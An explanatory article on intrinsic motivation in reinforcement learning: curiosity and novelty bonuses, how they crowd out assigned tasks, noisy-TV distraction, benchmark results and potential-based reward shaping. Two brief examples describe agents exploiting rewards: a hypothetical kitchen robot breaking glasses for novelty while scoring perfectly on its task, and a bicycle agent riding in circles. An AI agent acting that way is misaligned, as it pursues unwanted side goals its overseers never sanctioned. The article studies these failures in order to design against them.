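# Weighing an agent's own exploration drives against the goals people assign to it

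## What are an agent's own drives, and why must they be weighed against assigned goals?

In open-ended learning, an agent keeps acquiring new skills and knowledge without a fixed, final task. The agent may be a robot arm at a table, a program playing a video game, or a language model working through a list of jobs. People assign it goals, and its designers also give it drives of its own, such as rewards for encountering something new or improving at a skill. Drives and goals often call for different actions. A kitchen robot with a half-learned grasp and a sink full of dishes can practise the grasp or wash the dishes, and its program has to determine which. Arbitration is the rule or mechanism that determines which drive or goal governs an agent's behaviour or learning at a given moment.

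### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most work on the problem uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. At each time step, the agent observes a state s (for a robot, the position of its arm and the objects on the table) and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward r. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

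More reward over what period? The usual answer is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17, so the agent does better by taking the shorter route. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value because rewards regularly follow it. Learning algorithms estimate values from experience and shift the policy toward actions that lead to higher-value states.

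All of this requires the agent to receive some reward now and then. The task reward, written r_E, scores progress on the goal that people assigned. It is often sparse, meaning that it is zero nearly everywhere and 1 when the agent reaches the goal. If the goal lies at the end of one exact sequence of 20 actions, with four choices at each step, an agent that acts at random will find that sequence about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Until it does, all its value estimates stay at zero, and it can't tell good actions from bad ones. A common simple remedy is to act at random a small fraction of the time and otherwise take the best action known so far, but this doesn't help when the agent has yet to learn which actions are better. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) describes a robot with a camera and an arm that earns reward only for grasping and lifting an object,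 which it will almost never do through random movements.

The standard way out is an intrinsic reward, written r_I, which the agent computes for itself. *Exploration Strategies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the methods, describes the most common form, a bonus added to the task reward:

r = r_E + β r_I

Here β is a priority weight, a number that sets how much one drive counts against another. The best-known demonstration used *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps and very few rewards. Most published agents had averaged close to zero on it. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) added a bonus for unfamiliar screens. Their agent was moving reliably through 15 of the rooms within 50 million frames, and one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

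### The main families of drive

In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) sort intrinsic rewards by whether they concern prediction or control. Curiosity, a drive to gain information, concerns prediction. The control group contains competence drives, which push an agent to get better at reaching goals or to gain control over its environment. Five measures cover most of the drives designers have built.

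Novelty is the easiest to compute. The agent keeps a count N(s) of its visits to each state and earns

r_I = 1 / √N(s)

so that a room it has never entered is worth more than the room it started in. In a large world the raw count is useless, since the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced it with a pseudo-count. A statistical model assigns the screen a probability ρ before the agent sees it and ρ′ after one more sighting, and the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ). If one sighting lifts the probability from 0.001 to 0.002, the screen counts as seen about once before; if it lifts it only to 0.00101, about a hundred times. With their β of 0.05, and a small constant of 0.01 added to the count to avoid dividing by zero, the weighted bonus starts at 0.5 and has dropped to about 0.005 by a pseudo-count of 100.

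Surprise is prediction error. The agent predicts the next state, ŝₜ₊₁, compares it with what happens, and earns the squared difference:

r_I = ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁‖²

A robot that pushes a can and expects it to slide earns a large reward for its wrong prediction when the can tips over. The weakness of this reward is that some things never become predictable. *Exploration Strategies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recounts a 2018 thought experiment in which a novelty-seeking agent finds a television showing random noise and stays in front of it forever.

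Information gain avoids that trap by measuring the change in the agent's beliefs. The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

r_I = KL(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

An agent knows that one of two doors is locked but has no idea which. Trying a door gives it one bit of information about which is locked, and trying again gives it no more. Tossing a coin it already knows to be fair also teaches it nothing about the coin, though it can't predict any toss.

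Novelty and information gain are closely related. Bellemare and colleagues proved, for a broad class of models, that the information gained from a state never exceeds one divided by its pseudo-count. Combined with an earlier result by Kolter and Ng, this implies that a bonus proportional to information gain alone shrinks too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour, so an agent's curiosity can be too weak for its task as well as too strong.

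Learning progress is the recent rate of change in an agent's success or prediction accuracy on an activity. If eₙ is its error after n observations, then

r_I = eₙ − eₙ₊₁

A robot rewarded for learning progress receives 3 when its error in predicting where a pushed cube will stop falls from 8 centimetres to 5. It receives nothing for watching television noise, where its error never falls, or for pushing a cube it has already mastered. Baldassarre notes, however, that this signal is noisy and slow to adjust. When the agent tracks its success at reaching goals instead of its prediction error, learning progress becomes a competence drive.

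Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures control over future states. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of actions A can carry about the state S′ that results:

r_I(s) = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where p(a) is the agent's way of choosing among its actions and I is mutual information. On an empty grid, an agent that can stay put or step in four directions has five possible outcomes in the middle of the floor, worth log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner two of the steps run into walls, leaving three outcomes and about 1.6 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore leaves corners.

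These drives change differently over time, which matters a good deal for arbitration. Baldassarre observes that a drive for material resources, such as hunger, goes away when the animal eats and later comes back, while a drive that measures the agent's own knowledge tends to go away for good once the agent has the knowledge. So the conflict between a well-built curiosity bonus and the task partly resolves itself as the agent learns. Empowerment doesn't fade with learning, because it measures a property of the situation and the agent's actions, regardless of what the agent has learned. The middle of the floor is worth 2.3 bits on both the first visit and the thousandth.

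### From psychology to learning machines

Psychologists raised the question before engineers did. The behaviourist theory of the 1940s explained action by bodily deficits such as hunger or pain. It had trouble explaining why animals spontaneously work at puzzles, as Harlow found in 1950, or learn a response merely to make a light come on, as Kish found in 1955. Some theorists added drives to explore and to manipulate. White objected in 1959 that exploration does not work like hunger, since it corrects no disturbance in the body, and proposed that animals seek to have an effect on their surroundings.

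Jürgen Schmidhuber first put the idea into computational form in 1991, with agents that were rewarded for errors in their own predictive model and, in a second version, for improvements in that model. Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez connected it to reinforcement learning proper in 2004. Their agent treated salient events, such as a change of light or sound, as goals, and learned a reusable skill for producing each one. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan published the typology of knowledge-based and competence-based drives that the field still uses. In 2010 Singh, Barto and colleagues studied where such rewards might come from by running a search, equivalent to evolution, over possible reward functions for agents looking for food in a small grid world. The best-performing functions rewarded the agents for opening boxes as well as for finding food, because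 some of the food was in boxes.

### Exploration as a means, and exploration for its own sake

That last experiment bears on the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation, on which much of the arbitration problem depends. Psychologists usually define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for its inherent satisfaction, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for some separable outcome. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, warn that the definition can become circular. The box-opening agents illustrate the difficulty, because they are rewarded for opening boxes, but that reward exists only because opening boxes led to food. Singh and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of motivation lie on a continuum. Baldassarre disagrees, at least about the drives that measure knowledge, because those are computed from the controller's internal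 state, while extrinsic drives are computed from the body, the environment or the user's goals. That seems right as a description of the mechanism, but it leaves open what the exploration is for, which only the designer can answer.

Animals will give up some reward to get information. In experiments that Oudeyer and colleagues review, monkeys had an even chance of a large or a small reward on every trial and first chose one of two pictures to look at. Only one of the pictures changed into a pattern that revealed which reward was coming. The average reward was the same whichever picture they chose, but the monkeys came to prefer the informative one. In a follow-up study, they kept choosing it even when it meant slightly less juice. They were in effect weighing information against juice, though different populations of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encoded the value of each.

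Engineers who add an exploration bonus to *Montezuma's Revenge* want exploration only as a means to a higher game score. If someone showed the agent where the keys were, the bonus would have no further use. In principle, the right amount of exploration is therefore whatever earns the most task reward by the end. But when designers value exploration for itself, because they want the agent to have a broad range of skills, task reward alone can't determine the right amount. Someone has to decide how much task reward to give up for more exploration.

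### Agents that set their own goals

In machine models, curiosity selects which action to try or which goal to pursue, write Oudeyer, Lopes and colleagues in the magazine *ERCIM News*. To pursue different goals, an agent needs a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), a single policy that takes a goal g as an input and acts to reach it. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description, such as target coordinates for a cube, paired with a function that measures progress toward it. The function might return 1 if the cube lies within a set distance of the target and 0 otherwise. Because one policy serves many goals, the agent can use hindsight learning. If a robot aims for the left corner but knocks the cube to the right edge, it can store the episode as a success at reaching the right edge and learn from that.

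An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generates, selects and practises its own goals. In each cycle, it observes the starting state, picks a goal, acts on it and stores what happened. It then relabels the episode in hindsight, computes its own reward and updates its policy. It may also revise its stock of goals and how it chooses among them. This loop does not use the task reward. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "autotelic" for agents whose goals come entirely from within. It calls an agent extrinsic if its goals come from outside, and teachable if it has its own goal generator that other agents can influence through instructions, demonstrations or feedback. A household robot with its own drives would presumably have to be teachable.

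Sigaud and colleagues also define open-endedness precisely. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time t, it will later produce something new to that observer, so novelty depends on who is observing. They keep the definition deliberately minimal and admit that it doesn't require the agent's performance to improve. For example, a process that sets the goals of counting to 10, then to 11, then to 12 would satisfy an undemanding observer forever. The definition also doesn't require the new goals to be useful to anyone.

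### The two-phase picture

The standard test of such an agent's usefulness has two phases. In the intrinsic phase, it explores freely, with no assigned task or external reward. In the extrinsic phase, people score it on tasks it did not know about beforehand.

Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-X*, describe the benchmark that follows this scheme most strictly. A simulated robot arm stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. The intrinsic phase lasts 15 million steps of 5 milliseconds, or about 20.8 hours of simulated time. Then come 50 tasks. In each, the robot sees an image of the objects in some arrangement, the organisers move them, and the robot has 50 seconds to restore the arrangement. An object earns 1 point in exactly the right place and 0.25 if it is 10 centimetres off. Formally, the robot must use the intrinsic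 phase to find policy parameters θ that maximise

E over goals g ∼ τ(g) of [ E over actions from π(a | s, g, θ) of R(g) ]

where τ(g) is the distribution of possible tasks and R(g) the total reward on task g. The reward comes entirely from the second phase and, for practical purposes, the learning entirely from the first. The robot may go on learning during the test, but 50 seconds is too short for that to help much.

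The scheme gives a fair comparison between agents that have practised quite different things, though Sigaud and colleagues point out that it does not measure open-endedness itself. It also makes arbitration trivial, because the agent has no assigned task during the 20.8 hours and hardly any time to explore during the tests. Working robots rarely have such separate phases. A robot may need to learn how to handle an object while carrying out a user's task with it, and Baldassarre concludes that such cases call for mechanisms to arbitrate between the two kinds of motivation.

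### Two ways for exploration to go wrong

Once the phases overlap, exploration can harm the assigned goal by taking the time, data or behaviour that the goal required. The agent in front of the noisy television fails only in this way, since it does nothing that anyone would forbid but never does its assigned task.

Exploration subverts an assigned goal when it leads the agent to pursue something people did not want, or to break a limit they set. For example, the kitchen robot might find shattering glass rewarding because it is hard to predict, and drop a few glasses each evening after finishing the dishes on time. It would still earn a perfect task reward. Unlike crowding out, which lowers r_E and may be fixed with more time or a smaller β, subversion may not lower r_E at all, because the people who wrote the task reward may never have thought to mention the glasses. A rule that prevents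 one of these failures may therefore not prevent the other.

### Where arbitration can sit

Designers have five places in which to put the rule.

The most common way to weigh an agent's exploration drive against its assigned goal is to combine them in the reward. The agent learns from r_E + β r_I, where r_E rewards the assigned task, r_I rewards exploration, and β sets the weight on exploration. This is simple to do, but someone has to choose β. Bellemare and colleagues chose 0.05 after a coarse search. A policy trained on the sum also has no separate modes for working and exploring, so an observer can't tell which the agent is doing at a given moment.

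Under a timing rule, the agent explores during some periods and does the task during others. The two-phase benchmark is the extreme version. Finer schedules switch between exploration and the task from one episode to the next, or within a single episode.

In a goal-conditioned agent, the rule for weighing drives against assigned goals can govern the choice of goal. Assigned and self-made goals enter the policy through the same input, g, so the mechanism that picks g decides between them. It may favour goals on which the agent has recently made progress. In robots with several purposes, it may also have to rank needs, which the designer hardwired, against missions, which the robot learned from its user.

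Designers can also change what counts as interesting by redefining r_I without changing its weight. Pathak and colleagues did this in 2017 with an agent that earned reward for prediction error. They trained it to infer which action had led from one state to the next, and measured prediction error only in the features it learned for that task. Those features tend to leave out whatever the agent's actions do not affect.

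Finally, limits on action, such as a cap on a gripper's force or a list of forbidden commands, remove options before the agent weighs any drive or goal, so they hold at every value of β.

A single design can fit in several of these places. Agent57, an Atari-playing system from 2020, chooses how to balance its intrinsic and task rewards at the start of each episode. Its developers presented this as a way to shape the reward. Colas and colleagues suggest reading the balance as a goal the agent sets itself, which would make Agent57 autotelic.

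## How does curiosity crowd out an assigned task?

An agent can maximise the usual weighted sum of rewards, r = r_E + λ r_I, and still neglect its task, as a small example shows. Here λ is the same priority weight as β.

### The corridor

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 stands in a corridor, ten steps from the exit. Reaching the exit gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. Beside the agent is a source of endless novelty, which gives an intrinsic reward of 0.05 per step for as long as the agent stays. There is no other intrinsic reward, and the agent multiplies intrinsic reward by a weight λ before adding it to task reward. Walking to the exit is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Staying is worth 0.05λ/(1 − 0.99) = 5λ. So the agent abandons the task once λ exceeds about 0.18.

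The change is abrupt. At λ = 0.17 the agent walks straight to the exit, and at λ = 0.19 it never leaves. It gains nothing by dividing its time, because lingering for k steps and then leaving is worth

5λ(1 − 0.99ᵏ) + 0.904 × 0.99ᵏ

which is a weighted average of staying forever and leaving at once, and so never beats the better of the two. Patience makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.999, the exit is worth 0.990 and the novelty 50, and the threshold for λ falls to about 0.02.

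If the bonus instead fades as a count-based bonus does, the agent receives 0.05/√n on its nth step beside the source. Each step of waiting delays the exit and lowers its value by 1% of 0.904, or about 0.009, so the agent stays only while λ × 0.05/√n is larger than that. With λ = 1, more than five times the old threshold, it leaves after 30 steps. If the count carries over to the next episode, the agent leaves immediately in that episode. With a fading bonus, the agent delays the task rather than abandoning it, but the delay grows with the square of λ. At λ = 10 the agent waits about 3,000 steps, which may be longer than the episode.

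*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar trap. Every location is new at the start of training, so the agent can keep collecting novelty bonuses along a corridor at the bottom of the map and miss easily found task rewards at the top. The best value of λ, the weight on the novelty bonus, differs between tasks and can change during training, so the paper's method adjusts it automatically through constrained optimisation. The experiments used random network distillation (RND), a novelty bonus equal to the agent's error in imitating a fixed, randomly initialised network. This error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar. Adding the bonus greatly improved performance on *Montezuma's Revenge* but clearly reduced it on another Atari game, *James Bond*.

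### Noise that never stops being surprising

Even a simple source of random noise can supply endless novelty. If a pixel flickers at random between 0 and 1, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent trains. A screen full of such pixels is the "noisy TV" of the 2018 thought experiment.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, state the problem formally by splitting the next observation into a part that the agent could learn to predict and a random part:

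o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

More data reduces the agent's uncertainty about g, the learnable part of the outcome, but never its uncertainty about ε, the noise, and a bonus for raw prediction error rewards the agent for both. The noise may be present whatever the agent does, like a television that is already on, or the agent may trigger it, like a television it turns on with a remote control. The 2017 design by Pathak and colleagues uses features related to the agent's actions, so it can leave out a television in the background but not one that the agent switches on.

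Hou and Du's team tested this in *MountainCar*, a simple control task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They added an action that froze the car and returned random readings. With that action available, the share of 100 regions of the car's possible positions and speeds that the Pathak design visited fell from 91% to 13%, and RND's share fell from 46% to 28%.

The obvious remedy is to reward only the part of the error that can still shrink. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) subtract an estimate of the error that will remain when learning is complete. For the flickering pixel, that leaves 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. They show that Schmidhuber's two 1991 designs are special cases of this rule. Rewarding raw error assumes that the remaining error is zero, while rewarding improvement uses the error after one more update as a noisy estimate of it. Bhaskara and Wang instead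 train a separate network to make the estimate. In a small grid world with both learnable and random events, their agent modeled its surroundings faster and more accurately than agents rewarded using prediction error, visit counts or RND.

Hou and colleagues reward learning progress instead, using a second network to predict what the error was before the latest update. Their agent's coverage in *MountainCar* fell only from 77% to 67% when they added the noise. But without the noise, four of the six rival methods covered more than their agent did.

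Designers can also train an ensemble of predictors and reward the agent where they disagree. All of them eventually predict 0.5 for the flickering pixel, so its reward vanishes. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, compared seven exploration methods on twelve simulated tasks, five of them with noise that depended on the agent's actions. On the three noisy grid-world tasks, two methods that relied on ensemble disagreement kept succeeding, while the other five dropped to almost no successes. Those five included RND, the Pathak design and a hybrid that multiplied disagreement by a bonus for novelty within the episode.

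Joseph and Fechner's team seem to go too far in describing disagreement as immune to such noise by construction. The predictors agree about noise only after they have seen enough of it, and in the *MountainCar* test an ensemble's coverage still fell from 91% to 61%.

Few of these experiments measured how much the distraction reduced performance on an assigned task, which is different from coverage. In one that did, Hou and colleagues gave Atari agents two extra idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. A novelty method called EME had the best score on the ordinary version of *Space Invaders*. With the photographs added, EME lost its entire score, while the learning-progress agent lost 3.9%.

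*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a milder effect in a maze of four rooms. The agent earned a task reward with weight 2 for reaching the far corner and an RND bonus with weight 1. In one room off the shortest path to the goal, it received an extra sensor reading that changed at random. It spent two to four times as much of each episode in that room as SGCRL, an agent that receives a goal but no reward or separate bonus. The difference persisted after the RND agent had found the goal. The RND agent's success rate was 90% without the noise and fell by only about 11% with it, compared with 8% for SGCRL. An episode counted as a success if the agent reached the goal at any point, so the agent could waste a good deal of time without lowering its success rate.

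### Bonuses that outlast their usefulness

Even a bonus that fades properly can still affect behaviour through the agent's value estimates. Suppose an agent has learned to value a side room at 0.5, entirely because of bonuses that have since run out, while the path to its task is worth 0.3. If each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its true value of zero, the agent will enter the room five more times before it switches to the path. Neighbouring rooms can also keep each other's values high, since each leads to the other. Morere and Ramos (2020) warn in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* that agents may over-explore for this reason, or get stuck oscillating between neighbouring states.

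Lowering λ does not fix this immediately. As Morere and Ramos point out, a new λ affects only future rewards, and the old bonuses are already included in the estimates.

A fading bonus also makes the agent's values harder to learn. The task reward for reaching the exit is always 1, but the bonus for the same step shrinks from one visit to the next, so the agent needs more data to estimate a changing quantity. An agent that learns from stored experience may also train on a bonus of 0.05 for a step that would now earn 0.005. A constant bonus avoids these problems but can distract the agent forever.

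### Time spent on irrelevant skills

An agent can also waste training on things it can learn but doesn't need for its task. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by adding a vertical axis to their maze. The agent could move up and down but never needed to, because the start and the goal were on the same level. The extra axis increased the number of cells from 121 to 1,331. An agent that spread its 300,000 training steps evenly over them would spend only about 27,000 on the level where the task took place. The RND agent visited 65% of the cells, and SGCRL visited 40%.

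Remedies for the noisy TV problem do not help here, because nothing is random. An agent rewarded for learning progress would still earn reward for getting better at moving up and down until it had mastered the skill. A robot among objects that its user doesn't care about has the same problem. If training time is limited and the task is fixed, practicing vertical movement leaves fewer steps for the task.

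### What the benchmarks found

For several years, researchers judged exploration bonuses largely by *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues questioned that habit because published agents differed in their learning algorithms and training times as well as their bonuses. Their fuller follow-up, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), tested four bonuses with a single strong learning algorithm, Rainbow: two kinds of pseudo-count, RND and the Pathak design. It compared the results on 60 Atari games with those of ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random.

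On *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with pseudo-count and RND bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points after 200 million frames, far more than with ε-greedy exploration. But on six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference overall, and ε-greedy was clearly better on *Gravitar*. Across the full set of games, improvements on some roughly offset losses on others. After 50 million frames, for example, one pseudo-count agent had 19,228 points on *Seaquest*, where ε-greedy had 4,916, but only 9,151 on *Up'n Down*, where ε-greedy had 15,097.

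Tuning λ on a hard game might have set it too high for easy ones, so the team tuned it again on five other games. The best λ for that pseudo-count fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, yet the agents still did no better on easy games outside the tuning set. More training did not make the bonuses more useful either. With a billion frames, scores on the hard games mostly levelled off, and some fell.

These results fit the corridor example, but crowding out isn't the only explanation. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that the bonuses may have been redundant because Rainbow already replays rare and important experiences more often. The most consistent gains came from adding adjustable noise to the agent's network, a form of exploration that leaves the task reward unchanged.

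Later benchmarks include better methods, but still no bonus that suits every task. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning-progress agent of Hou and colleagues began scoring within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million. In the 2026 comparison by Joseph and colleagues, their own method had the best average. It rewards ensemble disagreement, minus whatever earlier steps in the same planned sequence would already reveal. But a method that rewards visiting widely spread states had about twice as many successes on one noise-free maze, though almost none after the researchers added noise. All seven methods trained without task reward, so the comparison shows where each drive leads an agent, but not how much of an assigned task the agent would give up to follow it.

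Intrinsic reward may not even produce the broadest exploration. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compares people with trained agents in an open-world game, using five measures of exploration. An agent rewarded for the game's achievements did better on most of these measures than agents rewarded for entropy (variety in what they encounter) or information gain. However, the achievement reward was tailored to the game's structure, which gave that agent an advantage that designers can't always provide.

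### When maximising curiosity is poor exploration

Weak results like these could mean that agents are bad at maximising their intrinsic rewards. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, set that possibility aside by asking what an agent would learn if it maximised those rewards perfectly.

Their criterion is counterfactual information: how well the record of what an agent did can substitute for the record it would have had if it had acted differently. Suppose one way of acting produces a record E and another would have produced a record T. A decoder G is a rule, possibly a randomised one, that turns E into an imitation of T without being told which of the possible worlds is the real one. The error of the best decoder is

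δ(E, T) = minimum over G of [ maximum over worlds Q of d(G(E) in Q, T in Q) ]

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two records give to any event. One policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time, it can bring this error as close to zero as anyone likes for every finite record the other could produce. The measure has a practical meaning. If someone later uses the record to choose among options with payoffs between 0 and 1, relying on the imitation instead of the real thing lowers the best expected payoff by at most δ.

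Viteri and Barrett's team describe a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes dark. If it plays, the display stays on, showing a digit that the agent controls and a colour that changes at random. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

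Inspecting is strictly better by their criterion. An agent that inspected can fake a record of the display, because it already knows the rule by which the display works. An agent that played cannot fake the inspection result, because any finite silence is compatible with an alarm that rings later. If s is the probability that the agent inspects, its error in reproducing the inspection result is (1 − s)/2, so an agent that always plays does no better than a coin toss. Yet several common rewards favour playing:

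- A count-based bonus pays more for the varied display than for a dark one. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises it skips inspection.
- A reward for surprise keeps paying for the random colours, as with the noisy TV.
- Empowerment pays one bit whenever the agent can set the digit on the display, and nothing when the display is dark.

Information gain fails more subtly. An agent that discounts later rewards inspects. But if the agent adds up its information gain over an unlimited time without discounting, every policy earns exactly two bits, all of its initial uncertainty, so it has no reason to prefer inspection. Playing also earns the full two bits because the agent becomes ever more confident that a silent alarm will stay silent. Its average uncertainty approaches zero, although it can never rule out a very late alarm.

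Other measures of learning can go wrong even when there are few possibilities. Suppose an agent can learn either four unknown bits at once or three of them one at a time. Information gain correctly values these options at 4 and 3. A reward for the total absolute change in the agent's beliefs values them at 1.875 and 3, so it favours the option that teaches the agent less.

Information gain does succeed under fairly simple conditions. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent gives every world a nonzero initial probability, then strictly better exploration always earns higher total undiscounted information gain. The same holds for any reward that adds up to the change in a single, suitably curved score of the agent's beliefs. The proof depends on the probability of the least likely world. If that probability is 0.01,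 a decoder with an average error of 0.0001 can have an error of at most 0.01 in any one world. The proof doesn't apply to the alarm machine, which has infinitely many possible delays whose probabilities have no smallest value.

They also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, for any set of worlds, by measuring the decoding errors directly. No algorithm can compute this score in general. They tested a simplified version on 22 small planning problems. Policies chosen with it had lower error than those chosen with a standard belief-based reward in 18 problems, equal error in two, and higher error in two. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they designed the comparison after inspecting the cases, and an earlier test with criteria fixed in advance had produced no wins.

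## Can curiosity and the task share one reward without changing what the agent finally does?

The corridor agent neglects its task because it maximises r_E + λ r_I, and the best policy for that sum may not be the best policy for r_E. A designer who wants exploration only as a means to the task wants a guarantee that every policy that is best for the sum is also best for the task. Researchers call this property policy invariance. Methods for combining the two rewards differ greatly in how strongly they guarantee it, and a strong guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent learns well.

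### A fixed weight and a shrinking one

A hand-set weight gives no guarantee unless the designer already knows a lot about the task. In the corridor, any λ below about 0.18 is safe when the agent starts ten steps from the exit. If it starts 100 steps away, the exit is worth only 0.366 and the limit falls to 0.073. To calculate a safe weight, the designer must know how much task reward the agent loses to each distraction, which usually means having already solved the task. A very small λ would be safe almost anywhere, but it would hardly make the agent explore.

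Chen and colleagues searched for the best λ separately on several Atari games and found no value that helped consistently. A bonus about as large as the task reward made the RND agent much better at *James Bond* and worse at *Yars' Revenge*. Knowing how hard a game is to explore didn't help in choosing λ either. Researchers regard *James Bond* as easy to explore, but the agent did better on it with a large bonus than with a small one.

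Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues published in 2022, reduces the weight λ by a fixed amount after every episode until it reaches zero. The agent then trains on task reward alone, so with enough further training it should learn an optimal policy for the task. Suppose λ falls from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes in the corridor, and the agent always does what is best at the current weight. It sits beside the source of novelty for about 820 episodes before it starts walking to the exit. The guarantee still holds, but those episodes are wasted. A faster schedule would waste fewer episodes but might end exploration before the agent had found the exit.

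Phasing out the exploration bonus can hurt the agent in harder environments. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran PIES on *Montezuma's Revenge* with RND as the bonus, and the bonus's weight reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped quickly as the weight approached zero and never recovered.

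### Bonuses that vanish with uncertainty

A bonus can also shrink without a schedule, as the agent learns. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves this for information gain. The proof assumes that the next state is an unknown function f of the current state and action, plus random noise, and that the agent starts with a probability distribution over what f might be. If these initial beliefs don't rule out the true f, and data can distinguish it from the alternatives, the beliefs concentrate on the true f as observations accumulate. Information gain then tends to zero, and the values the agent computes from r_E + λ r_I converge to those it would compute from r_E alone.

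The convergence can be very slow. For one standard type of model, the bonus shrinks after n observations at the rate

n^(−1/(2 + d/k))

where d is the number of dimensions in the state and action together and k measures how smooth f is. With k = 2, the rate is n^(−1/3) for two dimensions and n^(−1/6) for eight. In the corridor with λ = 1, the agent leaves once the bonus falls from 0.05 to about 0.009. The count-based bonus took 30 steps to do that. A bonus following the two-dimensional rate exactly would take about 170 observations, and one following the eight-dimensional rate about 28,600. These rates describe data that the agent gathers passively, and an agent that chooses its observations well may do better. Still, for a robot with many joints, "eventually" could be a long time.

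Caron and colleagues tested the idea in a version of *MountainCar* whose noise varied with the car's position and speed. When the car was driven at random, expected information gain fell toward zero, while prediction error levelled off well above zero. They then gave the information bonus to an agent that planned ahead with a learned model. It solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 of 20 for the same planner with a bonus for overall unpredictability. Planning mattered too, because in a version with constant noise, an agent that only added the information bonus to rewards it had already collected got the minimum score in every run.

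The bonus vanishes only when the agent has learned its environment, including parts that are irrelevant to the task, such as the maze's vertical axis. Bellemare and colleagues' result implies that the bonus can also vanish before the agent has found the exit.

### Potential-based shaping

For an exact guarantee, the designer has to restrict the form of the bonus. In a well-known case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a bicycle for moving toward a goal, and it learned to ride in small circles. It earned reward whenever it approached the goal and lost nothing when it moved away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to remove such loopholes. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change:

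F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Moving away now costs about as much as moving closer earns. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as do the two terms for s₂, the two for s₃, and so on. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the process never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero, so for every policy π

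V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

where V is the policy's value without shaping and V′ its value with it. Shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy that starts in s, so the whole ranking survives, from best to worst. The same holds for single actions. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the policy, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and since Φ(s) does not depend on a, the best action stays the best.

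Suppose the potential in the corridor is −0.05 times the distance to the exit, so it is −0.5 at the start and 0 at the exit. The first step forward earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−0.45) + 0.5, or 0.0545. Standing still earns 0.005 per step, which adds up to 0.5 over unlimited time after discounting. Walking to the exit earns the same 0.5 in shaping rewards plus 0.904 for the task. The two policies therefore still differ by 0.904, the same as without shaping. But the agent now gets a signal at the first step, before it has seen the exit.

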